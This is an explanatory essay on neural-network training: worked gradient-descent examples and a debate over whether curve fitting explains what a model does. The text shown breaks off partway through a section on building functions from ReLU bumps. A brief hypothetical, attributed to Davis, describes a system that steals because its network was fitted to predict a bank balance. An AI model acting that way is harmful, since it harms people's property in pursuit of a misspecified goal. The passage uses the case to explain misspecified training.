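# Neural networks as fitted functions: what training does, and whether that explains how a model behaves

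## What happens when a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes standing for the words of a sentence. It then outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat, or a probability for each word that might come next. Training sets the adjustable numbers. A computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Chatbots, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all trained this way.

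Engineers can write down the procedure for training a neural network in a few lines, but people disagree about how much it explains. Some think that knowing a chatbot is a function fitted to text is enough to understand what it is and why it answers as it does. Others think this leaves out the interesting part. It is hard to judge between these views without seeing what the fitting consists of.

### The function

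A network is usually written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of all the adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. After training, the parameters stay fixed while the input changes with every use.

Inside, the function is a chain of layers. A layer first forms weighted sums: it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Then it puts each sum through a simple nonlinear step. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, writes the whole chain as

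f(x; θ) = σ_N(W_N σ_{N−1}( … σ_1(W_1 x + b_1) … ) + b_N)

where each W holds the weights of one layer, each b holds its constants, and σ is the nonlinear step. The parameters θ are all the W's and b's together. The most common nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Without the ReLU, max(0, x), a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can. For example, if one layer computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies by 3 and adds 4, the result is 6x + 7, which one layer could have computed. The ReLU puts bends into the function. The function 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) is zero for negative x, climbs with slope 2 until x reaches 1, and then falls with slope −1. These two units produce two bends, and a network with many units in many layers can produce an enormous number of them.

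Engineers choose a network's architecture, which is the number of layers, their sizes and the way they connect. They do not choose the weights, which start out as random numbers, so an untrained network computes a function that has no practical use.

### Fitting a line to two points

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples called the training data. For numerical outputs, a common loss is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, averaged over the examples.

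With the examples held fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters. For each parameter one can therefore ask how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little and the others stayed put. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives the rule in its standard form:

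new θ = old θ − η × gradient

The number η (eta) is the step size, also called the learning rate.

The smallest useful case has one parameter and no nonlinear step. Let the function be y = wx, and let the training data be the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). For a given w the outputs are w and 2w, so the loss is

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

and its slope is 5(w − 2). Start at w = 0. The loss is 10 and the slope is −10, which means that the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.1 the update gives w = 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. At w = 1 the slope is −5, so the next update gives 1.5.

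| Steps taken | w | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0.00001 | −0.01 |

Each step halves the distance to 2, because the new distance is (1 − 0.1 × 5) times the old one. The value 2 comes from the data, without anyone writing an instruction to double the input.

Whether training converges depends on the step size. At 0.2, the first step takes w exactly to 2. At 0.4, w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. At 0.5, w goes to 5, then −2.5, then 8.75, and the loss grows without limit.

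For x = 3, which was not among the examples, the fitted function gives about 6. The two points are not enough to determine whether that is right. It is right if they came from a process that doubles its input. But 2ˣ also passes through both points, and if they came from that function, the right answer is 8 and further steps of gradient descent on the same points will not correct the error.

A network generalises when it gives good outputs on inputs that were not in its training data. This is the purpose of training, since people already have the answers for the training examples. To measure generalisation, practitioners hold back some examples, called the test data, and compute the loss on them after training. Freeborn describes memorisation, by contrast, as the rote storage of training data. For example, a table that lists only (1, 2) and (2, 4) has zero loss on those pairs but gives no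 output for 3.

### More parameters

With more parameters, the rule stays the same, but finding the slopes takes more work. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would take a billion runs per step for a network with a billion parameters. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the slopes in a single backward pass.

A network with two parameters is enough to show how training adjusts them. The network computes y = v·max(0, ux), with u and v both starting at 1, and the only training example has input 1 and target 2. In the forward pass, the inner unit gives 1, the output is 1, and the squared error is 1. In the backward pass, the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 per unit of output. The output changes by 1 per unit of v, so the slope for v is −2. The output also changes by 1 per unit of the inner value, which changes by 1 per unit of u, so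 the slope for u is −2 × 1 × 1 = −2. A step of size 0.1 raises both parameters to 1.2, which raises the output to 1.44 and reduces the error from 1 to 0.31. In a large network, the backward calculation goes through every layer in the same way, reusing at each layer the results from the layer above. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) counts this among the crucial reasons why training with millions of parameters is feasible.

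To save computation on large datasets, each training step in practice uses only a small random batch of examples, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, makes the steps noisier but much faster to compute. In the two-point case at w = 0, the first point alone gives a slope of −4 and the second alone gives −16. Each is a rough estimate of the true slope, −10, which is their average.

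The loss in the two-point case is a bowl with a single lowest point, but the loss of a real network is, according to the same lectures, a complex non-convex function of the parameters. It can have many valleys, and the rule is not guaranteed to end in the deepest one.

In a mid-sized example, Freeborn sampled 262,144 points from a formula for a hilly landscape with a central peak and a crater. He then trained a network of about 700 parameters for 4,000 rounds to minimize the mean squared error between its outputs and the sampled values. The fitted landscape has the peak and the crater in the right places, and its surface is made of many small flat facets.

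Laboratories now use refined versions of the update rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains its recent models with a method called Muon, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes as a preconditioned gradient descent. Muon transforms the gradient before taking the step, so progress depends less on how steep the loss is in each direction. The computer still finds the gradient of a loss and moves the parameters to lower it.

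### Language models

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 64,000 possible tokens. The last layer produces a score for each token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

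Nobody has to label the examples, because the desired output at each position in a document is the token that comes next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token.

Suppose the text so far is "she put the kettle on the" and the document continues with "stove". If the network gives "stove" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. The loss would be zero at a probability of 1 and 4.61 at 0.01, so it is large when the network gives the correct token almost no chance. Backpropagation finds the slope of this loss for every parameter, and the update moves the parameters to make "stove" more probable after those words. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the other tokens together lose whatever "stove" gains.

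Training on other documents pushes the probabilities in the opposite direction. If 70 of 100 passages with this opening continue with "stove" and 30 with "hob", the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives those words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A network that gave "stove" 0.99 and "hob" 0.01 would have an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore fits the network to the whole spread of continuations in the data, and even a perfect fit leaves some loss.

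Otherwise, this is the same procedure as fitting the line to the two points. The parameters θ replace w, −log p replaces the squared error, and a large part of the public internet replaces the points (1, 2) and (2, 4).

Developers train such a model in stages. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, uses a large general dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of good answers to questions, chosen for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or programs score them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more probable. All these stages adjust parameters by following a gradient.

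*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such sequence. DeepSeek pre-trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to make separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialist models' outputs.

That model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process any one token. The rest are in groups that the network switches on for other tokens. The *K2-Horizon* family ranges from about 1 billion to 379 billion parameters, and its developers pre-trained even the smallest member on 5 trillion tokens, more than four thousand for each parameter. Kimi (2026), the model line of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026 with K3. Moonshot has since released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown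 large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

The computation used in training has grown even faster than the models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that for leading language models it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. The group also estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, compared with about a dozen for a single step in the two-point example.

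### Two claims about fitting

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network: an architecture, a dataset, a loss to lower and a rule for lowering it. Experimenters can inspect all of these and record every weight and gradient during training. They think a theory is difficult to develop because these ingredients interact in complex ways that are very hard to follow.

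According to the description so far, which we can call the fitting account, training tunes the parameters of a function so that its outputs match examples. This is true of both a line through two points and a chatbot. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* presents deep networks as a curve-fitting technique and gives them a deliberately dull name in its title. Freeborn agrees that, in the literal sense, deep networks "really are sophisticated curve fitters".

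The stronger sufficiency claim is that the fitting account alone explains what a trained model does. One can accept the fitting account and reject this claim, as Freeborn does. He grants that networks fit curves, but argues that the fitted function often contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in its subject matter, and that the function predicts reliably because of this internal model.

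Even the line through two points shows the gap between the claims. "Gradient descent fitted it to examples" doesn't fully explain why the function gives 6 when the input is 3, because the same procedure applied to (1, 5) and (2, 10) would have produced a function that gives 15. A full explanation includes the two points, the choice of the form wx, the resulting value of w, and the multiplication of 2 by 3. For a line, all of that fits in one sentence, and it is easy to overlook how much it adds to the word "fitted". Nobody can write the corresponding sentence for a model with a trillion parameters, and the dispute is over whether an explanation that stops at "fitted" is then missing anything.

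## The claim that fitting is the whole explanation, and the objection to it

The claim that fitting is the whole explanation has careful defenders. They think the important facts about a network are facts about its data and training, and that looking inside it for something more is a mistake, or at least hopeless for now.

### Going back to the data

Zack M. Davis, a programmer, wrote *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* after reading the standard textbooks on deep learning. He was reacting to some people who worry about AI and compare training a network to breeding an animal that may turn on its owner. He found that the textbooks described only computational statistics.

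Davis agrees with some writers on AI risk that training a system on a loss does not produce a system that pursues that loss as its own goal, but he doesn't see why anyone would have expected it to. If you fit a line to some points by minimizing the squared error, the line does not contain a representation of squared error. The loss only determined how your choice of line responded to the points. So it makes no sense to ask what a loss leads to without saying what the data are. Davis's slogan for this is "the model is the dataset".

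The slogan is false if taken literally, because two different models can fit the same dataset, as 2x and 2ˣ did. It works better as advice about where to look first, and Davis gives good examples of this.

In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues got a computer to learn Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Davis points out that the underlying method, Q-learning, was two decades old. It kept a table of the score to expect from each possible move in each situation. A table doesn't work for a game like Pong, because the positions of the paddles and the ball vary continuously and the same situation almost never comes up twice. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network fitted to the same quantities, which gives similar values for similar situations. We can therefore explain, without examining any of the network's weights, why the system can handle ball positions that were not in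 its training data.

Davis also gives a hypothetical example, in which a system searches for actions and rates each one with a network fitted to predict the balance of a bank account. If theft raises the balance, the network will give theft a high rating and the system will steal. The network has generalised as expected, but the builder fitted the wrong function. Davis quotes a saying among engineers that if your network surprises you, you haven't looked closely enough at your training data.

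Davis's essay supports the claim that our default guess about a network should come from its data, but he does not claim that looking at the data is always enough. He grants that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how fitted functions do their tasks, and that this might be a grave risk. He also can't rule out that a fitted function might contain an agent, since almost anything can count as a function.

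### Fitting without rules

Some neuroscientists go further and argue that both brains and artificial networks work by fitting enormous numbers of parameters to enormous numbers of examples. In their view, neither needs to find the simple rules behind the examples.

A sine curve illustrates the view that fitting is the whole explanation. A large network trained on thousands of points from the curve between x = −5 and x = 5 will give good values for new points in that range. At x = 12 it will probably be far off, because it never learned the rule y = sin x. This failure matters less as the training data grow, because more of the new cases fall among old ones. Similarly, a person who has seen faces from every angle and in every light doesn't need a theory of faces to recognize them. On this view, people call networks black boxes only because they expect to find readable rules inside. Every weight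 can be inspected, and any neat rule found in the network is there because the data contained it.

Unlike the slogan, this claim predicts that networks will succeed near their data and fail far from them. Freeborn describes a case that matches this prediction. The psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers as examples. It got nearby even numbers right and gave nonsense for odd ones.

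But "near" is hard to define. One definition counts an input as near if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. Freeborn cites work by Balestriero and colleagues showing that, when each input consists of more than about a hundred numbers, a new input almost never lies inside that shape. Photographs and documents consist of far more numbers than that, so by this definition nearly every success of a practical network would be on an input that isn't near the training data.

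The usual fix is to measure nearness along a lower-dimensional surface on which realistic inputs lie. This may well be right, but the network has to learn that surface during training, and calling the result "interpolation" doesn't explain how it does so, which is the part that most needs explaining.

### The recipe as the only compact understanding

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, come to a similar position by asking what a person can understand. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can read all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how the trained network works.

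They think the reason is that some skills cannot be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, mostly without success, because after any small number of rules the remaining ones still matter a great deal. Everyday knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that one in a famous song is red, but no principle yields all three facts. A network that recognises ordinary objects has learned many such facts. Researchers trying to shrink such networks could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, which is still too many for anyone to read.

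The architecture, the loss, the learning rule and a note on the source of the data can fit on a page. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, for now, such a description is the best understanding available. They also suggest that neuroscientists should spend less time asking how the brain works and more asking how it learns to work.

This supports the sufficiency claim less than it may seem to. Lillicrap and Kording say that they cannot tell how a network picks one Go move over another. They also leave open the possibility that someone will find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They claim that the recipe is the best explanation available, but it could still be a poor one.

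The argument from compression also has a gap, because a system that is incompressible as a whole can still have parts that compress very well. A language model may contain both facts about balloons, which need a long list, and multiplication, which needs only a short procedure. Researchers have since traced some of the arithmetic circuits in a language model without first compressing its facts about balloons.

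### "Just curve fitting"

The best-known version of the claim is dismissive. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities, said that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". People often repeat the remark as though it showed there is little to explain.

In *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a 2018 interview in Quanta Magazine, Pearl made a more specific point about the limits of what data can show. A barometer falls before a storm. With enough records of barometers and storms, a fitted function can predict either from the other. But you can't use it to find out whether pushing the needle down by hand would cause a storm, because the records would look the same whether or not it would.

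Pearl arranges such questions on what he calls the ladder of causation. The first rung is observation, the second is intervention (what happens if we ban cigarettes?), and the third is the counterfactual (what if I had finished high school?). He held that curve fitting never leaves the first rung. Nevertheless, he told the interviewer that he was very impressed with machine learning, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

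Five years later, when Mackenzie (2023) asked him about ChatGPT in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said he had been forced to reconsider his proof of the limit. He had given the chatbot a puzzle in which a captain signals, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl attributed this to the training text, in which people write about causes, and said the restrictions of the ladder no longer hold.

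He still denied that ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, had a causal model of its own. He expected it to need prompting from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure, which anyone could test.

Pearl's argument was about the data. It applied to networks fitted to passive measurements and no longer applied when the data changed, even though the networks were still fitting curves. People who repeat his remark about curve fitting without the ladder of causation leave out the premise his argument depends on.

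*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes a 1988 complaint by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that network researchers treat learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". They thought that statistical modelling would never acquire the systematic rules that much of human thought requires. Their description of the method is still accurate, but it was a poor basis for predicting what the method could do. Networks now beat people at chess and Go and solve Math Olympiad problems.

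### 391 or 381

Suppose two language models receive the question "What is 17 × 23?" The first answers 391, which is right. The second answers 381.

Gradient descent tuned the parameters of both models to reduce error on examples, so that fact cannot explain why the first model answered 391 and the second answered 381. This is even clearer if one model answers 391 to the question in digits and 381 to the same question in words, because then the parameters are the same too.

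The phrase "to reduce error" may favour the right answer if the training text contains more correct products than wrong ones. But that explanation already relies on the data, and it makes the second model harder to understand.

Compare some explanations that would help. The model might carry out something like schoolbook multiplication:

3 × 17 = 51, 20 × 17 = 340, and 51 + 340 = 391.

Working out 3 × 17 means multiplying 3 by 7 to get 21, writing the 1 and carrying the 2. A model that carried 1 instead would get 41 rather than 51, and would then get 381 rather than 391 for 23 × 17.

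Or the model might exploit the fact that 17 and 23 lie equally far from 20:

(20 − 3) × (20 + 3) = 400 − 9 = 391.

A slip over the sign would now give 409, and it is hard to see how a small slip would give 381.

Or the model might have memorised the answer, in which case any error is possible and neighbouring products tell us little.

These three accounts explain the same correct answer, but they predict different mistakes and different behaviour on other sums. The fitting account is compatible with all three, so we cannot use it to determine which is true.

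### Hammers, strings and levels

The claim that fitting explains everything a model does is different from the argument that a model cannot really reason or understand because it is only a fitted function. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call the second argument the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The fallacy is to argue that a system lacks a mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract and less flattering terms, such as "statistical calculations" or "next-token predictions". Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings, though it would be silly to conclude from this that it cannot produce harmony.

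The argument that a model lacks a capacity because it is "just" a fitted function needs another premise, that nothing matching that description could have the capacity. Sometimes such a premise is true. A function of the form wx cannot compute squares, so "it's only a straight line" is a good reason to deny that it squares numbers. Most arguments that use "just" in this way lack such a premise, but Pearl supplied one in 2018, which made his argument worth answering.

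Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, calls it "too cheap" to dismiss language models just by redescribing them at a lower level. If next-token prediction is really just linear algebra, then linear algebra on a computer is really just logic gates, and there is no reason to stop at one description rather than the other. The same argument would dismiss people, since brains can be described as just moving chemicals around. Klein's objection carries some weight because he is not an enthusiast for language models. He thinks they model the text they were trained on and lack the capacities people used to write it.

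But exposing the fallacy does not show that a model can reason. A heap of hammers and strings also fits the description, and it cannot make music. Millière and Buckner conclude that one has to examine the behaviour and inner workings of trained models, because knowing their architecture, learning objective, size and training data is often not enough to settle the question.

A distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982 helps to sort these descriptions. He held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the inputs and what steps lead to the output. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. For 17 × 23, the computational description is that the system finds the product. The algorithmic description might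 be schoolbook multiplication or calculating 20² − 3², and the implementation description might concern the transistors in a pocket calculator.

Descriptions at different levels do not compete. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use this point to ease an old dispute over whether minds run on symbols. They suggest that grammar and logic describe the problem a speaker or reasoner has to solve, while neural networks may give a better account of the steps people take to solve it approximately.

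Rothschild studies learning in AI at the computational level, asking what learning problem a system solves. But a language model's history involves two problems. The first is lowering the loss on a large body of text, which training solves, and the second is whatever the trained model is asked to do, such as multiplying 17 × 23. The fitting account describes how training solved the first problem, but we can't deduce from it the steps by which the model solves the second.

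Rothschild's own findings also support the objection. He argues that one kind of error-driven learning lies behind language models, image generators and game-playing programs. But if a chatbot and a Go program owe their abilities to the same mechanism, that mechanism alone cannot explain why one writes poems and the other plays Go. Rothschild agrees that it is not the full explanation.

### What shaped the model

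In his 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that people who call a chatbot "just a next-token predictor" mistake the process that shaped it for a description of what happens inside it.

He compares the model with a person. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet people doing arithmetic do not think about reproducing, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Within a lifetime, according to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Yet people doing arithmetic follow steps such as carrying the one, and do not feel that they are predicting anything.

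Alexander's evidence from inside a language model comes from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters are already in the line and compare that number with the usual line width. The researchers found that it represents such quantities as positions along a helix-like curve in six-dimensional space, and that it compares them by rotating the curves. Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but nobody would have guessed these steps from that description.

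Alexander himself calls the comparison with evolution "slightly off". In the corrected version, evolution corresponds to the companies that design AI systems for profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of its senses. This version is less familiar, and it depends on predictive coding, a theory about the brain that could turn out to be wrong.

Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it works on genomes, which are far too small to contain a language or the face of one's mother, so people learn most of what they know during their lives. Gradient descent directly sets the weights that the model computes with. We should therefore expect training data to leave much more specific traces in a model than our ancestors' lives leave in a person's arithmetic. This favours Davis, because searching the training data is often a sensible way to understand why a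 model gave an odd answer, whereas nobody would study human evolution to find out why a child got a sum wrong.

The other difference is that a person multiplying 17 by 23 is not reproducing, whereas a language model predicts the next token each time it runs. "Next-token predictor" is therefore a fair description of what a model outputs when it is fresh from pre-training, as well as of how it was trained.

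Neither difference changes the main point, which is that an objective can shape a system without being one of the steps the system carries out. Davis dislikes the evolutionary picture, but he makes the same point when he says that a fitted line contains no squared error.

Alexander also believes that the steps inside a model look like "good, normal thinking" and draw on a model of the world. The comparison with evolution cannot establish this, because training for prediction could also produce a table of memorised answers, at least when the dataset is small. Anthropic's researchers found the helices by examining Claude, and any claim about how a model multiplies needs the same kind of evidence.

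### What the data and the architecture rule out

A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that this objection misrepresents it. On the defender's account, anyone who explains a model by fitting means that training on particular data shaped a particular architecture, not just that gradient descent took place. If one model answers 391 and another 381, something in how they were built or trained must have differed, even if only the random starting weights, and the defender would say that this difference explains the different answers.

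The reply is a good one, because the fuller account does rule things out. For example, the function y = wx, fitted to (1, 2) and (2, 4), cannot give 7 when x is 3. A model whose training text ended in 2023 cannot have learned from it who won an election in 2024.

A more surprising case involves GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which receives the number 940 as a single token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner say that this quirk explains much of why language models can struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers. This is a genuine explanation, and it relies entirely on how the model receives its input.

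Klein hopes to draw a much stronger conclusion from the architecture. He argues that human language requires mental formats with more structure than a list, such as trees or graphs. He also argues that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, supports list-like formats at best. If both premises are right, the simple language models he considers cannot be handling language the way people do, whatever data they were trained on.

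Griffiths and colleagues interpret the same architecture differently. In a transformer, information at one position in a text can direct the model to another position. They see this as a way of looking things up in memory, which is central to computing with symbols. They also report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure that did not appear in its training data.

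The transformer's design is public, so both sides have all the facts about it. They disagree about what trained models do with that design, and it is hard to see how to settle that without studying the models.

A complete recipe lists the architecture, all the data, the loss, the learning rule, the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Apart from small differences in how chips round numbers, this recipe determines every weight in the trained model and therefore the answer 391. In that sense, the defender is right that fitting is the whole explanation.

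But the only known way to get from that recipe to 391 is to train the model again and ask it for 17 × 23. This produces a second copy of the model and the same answer, without showing how the model got it.

The recipe that Lillicrap and Kording recommended was attractive because it was short, but it was short only because it pointed to the data instead of including it. Without the data, the recipe doesn't settle how the model will behave. With the data, it does, but it is then trillions of tokens long and nobody can take it in. To defend a recipe that is both short and complete, someone would have to show that a short summary of the data is enough. A fact about tokens may come close for GPT-3's trouble with numbers, but nobody has such a summary for the difference between 391 and 381.

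A phenomenon called grokking makes the gap easier to see. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher discovered it by forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on vacation. The network had long since memorised its training examples but did badly on new ones. Then it abruptly began to do well on them, with no change to the data, the architecture or the loss. Networks that go through this change also tend to become simpler inside by various measures. Gradient descent was at work throughout, so the fitting account was true both before and after the change. Someone who knew the architecture, the data and the loss, but not how long the run had lasted, could not have told whether the network would do well or badly on new examples.

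### Curve fitting and understanding

If calling a model a fitted curve leaves so much open, a fitted curve might also understand something. Freeborn thinks many fitted curves do, in part. On his account, a system understands a property of a target, such as a planet's position, to the extent that it meets four conditions. The system contains a model of the target that is adequate for the purpose. The model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links connect the parts of the model with the parts of the target. Finally, the system can use the model to derive predictions.

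Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could predict its position for a short while by interpolating. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn says that each understood more than the one before. Kepler was literally fitting a curve to data, but he differed from Brahe in which curve he fitted and how much followed from it.

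Freeborn makes the contrast with memorising precise by measuring the length of descriptions. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if stating it, and then stating whatever it leaves unexplained, takes less space than listing the data:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L is the length of the shortest code, in bits.

A system that memorises has to grow with the number of examples, but a system that uses a method does not. For example, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, and a table of them takes up about 14 kilobytes at 14 bits each. The table for three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries and takes up about 2 megabytes. The schoolbook method of multiplication needs the products of single digits and a rule for carrying, and both are the same for three-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers.

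Compression is not enough by itself, because a system can find a compact rule that relies on the wrong features. An image classifier, for example, may recognise cows by the grass behind them. Freeborn therefore adds a test of whether the prediction holds when features that should not matter are changed. For 17 × 23, one could swap the numbers, spell them out in words, or ask about 17 crates with 23 bottles in each. A model that answers 391 every time has passed a small version of the test.

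Freeborn expects most networks to do well on some such tests and badly on others. He calls their understanding fractured, meaning that it consists of many fragments, each reliable in its own region, and that the quantities a network uses often don't match the natural ones in its subject. This would explain why the same system can outperform people on a hard task but fail at an easy one.

He deliberately uses a minimal notion of understanding, which requires neither consciousness nor even a grasp of causes. He also withholds judgment on language models, since one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world. Anyone who thinks real understanding requires more will not be persuaded by his account, and need not be. But a fitted function could meet his conditions or fail them, and one has to examine the function to find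 out which.

### Three questions for any explanation

The question "Does fitting explain what the model does?" is too vague to settle, so it helps to ask three narrower questions. They apply to any explanation, whether it is based on the data, the architecture or the steps inside the network.

An explanation of why a model answered 381 instead of 391 has to include something that would have been different if it had answered 391, such as a wrong carry or a wrong answer in the training data. "Gradient descent reduced the loss" doesn't explain the answer, because it would be true in either case.

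Someone who wants to change how a model behaves can change the question, the trained network or the training. The fitting account is most useful for changes to training. Lillicrap and Kording observe that the architecture, loss and learning rule are far more useful than a finished set of weights to somebody who wants to build a modified system. The account is much less useful to somebody who has a finished model and wants to know which part of it to adjust. Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening also matters here. A researcher may observe that some internal activity tends to accompany wrong answers, but to learn whether it causes them, the researcher has to alter the activity and see whether the answer changes.

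What the model will do on new inputs depends on how it multiplies. If it uses the schoolbook method but carries 1 where it should carry 2, it should answer 404 instead of 414 for 18 × 23. If it relies on the two numbers being equally far from 20, it should be good at 18 × 22 and may struggle with 17 × 26. If it memorised 17 × 23, we can predict almost nothing about these other problems from its answer.

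An explanation can answer one of these questions well and the others badly. Someone who has seen a model get 98 out of 100 products right can reasonably predict that it will get the next one right, without knowing how it multiplies. If someone finds "17 × 23 = 381" forty times in the training data, and the correct product nowhere, they have a good answer to the first question and an obvious fix to try, but they still have to guess what answer the model will give for 18 × 23.

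## Which functions a network can represent

A network's architecture fixes a family of functions, and training can only pick a member of that family. For example, training can change w in y = wx, but no value of w will make the function square its input. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, in which the inputs feed directly into the output, have serious limits of this kind. Twenty years later, mathematicians proved that adding a single layer removes these limits, at least in principle. If larger networks had shared them, the architecture alone would have explained a good part of their behaviour.

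### The universal approximation theorem

A layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units. With one hidden layer of N units and a single output, a network computes

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where σ is the nonlinear step and w₁·x is the first unit's weighted sum of the inputs.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took inputs between 0 and 1 and a continuous σ that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε > 0, some number of units and some setting of the parameters give

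|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

This is the universal approximation theorem. In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989) proved a version that holds on any closed and bounded region and also allows σ to rise from 0 to 1 in jumps.

Neither version covers the ReLU, which grows without limit. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, among all reasonably well-behaved choices of σ, the theorem holds for exactly those that are not polynomials, including the ReLU. Polynomials fail because adding hidden units can't raise the degree of the output. If σ(z) = z², for example, every hidden unit computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic.

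The constants b matter too. With σ(z) = sin z and no constants, every function the network can represent changes sign when x does, so the network can't closely approximate cos x, which has the same value at x and −x.

The theorem requires f to be continuous, but in many practical tasks it isn't. A classifier should jump from "not a cat" to "cat" at some boundary, but a ReLU network's output is continuous, so it will be wrong somewhere near the boundary. Cybenko showed that a large enough network can confine these errors to as small a fraction of the region as you like.

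### Building a curve out of bumps

Cybenko's proof argues by contradiction and never constructs a network. With ReLUs and a single input, though, anyone can build one by hand. Write r(x) for max(0, x) and consider

T(x) = r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2)

When x is below 0, all three terms are zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first is nonzero, so T(x) = x. Between 1 and 2, the second is also nonzero, so T(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. Above 2, all three are nonzero, and T(x) = x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 2) = 0. The graph of T is therefore a triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is 0 everywhere else. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (He, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for bumps of any width.

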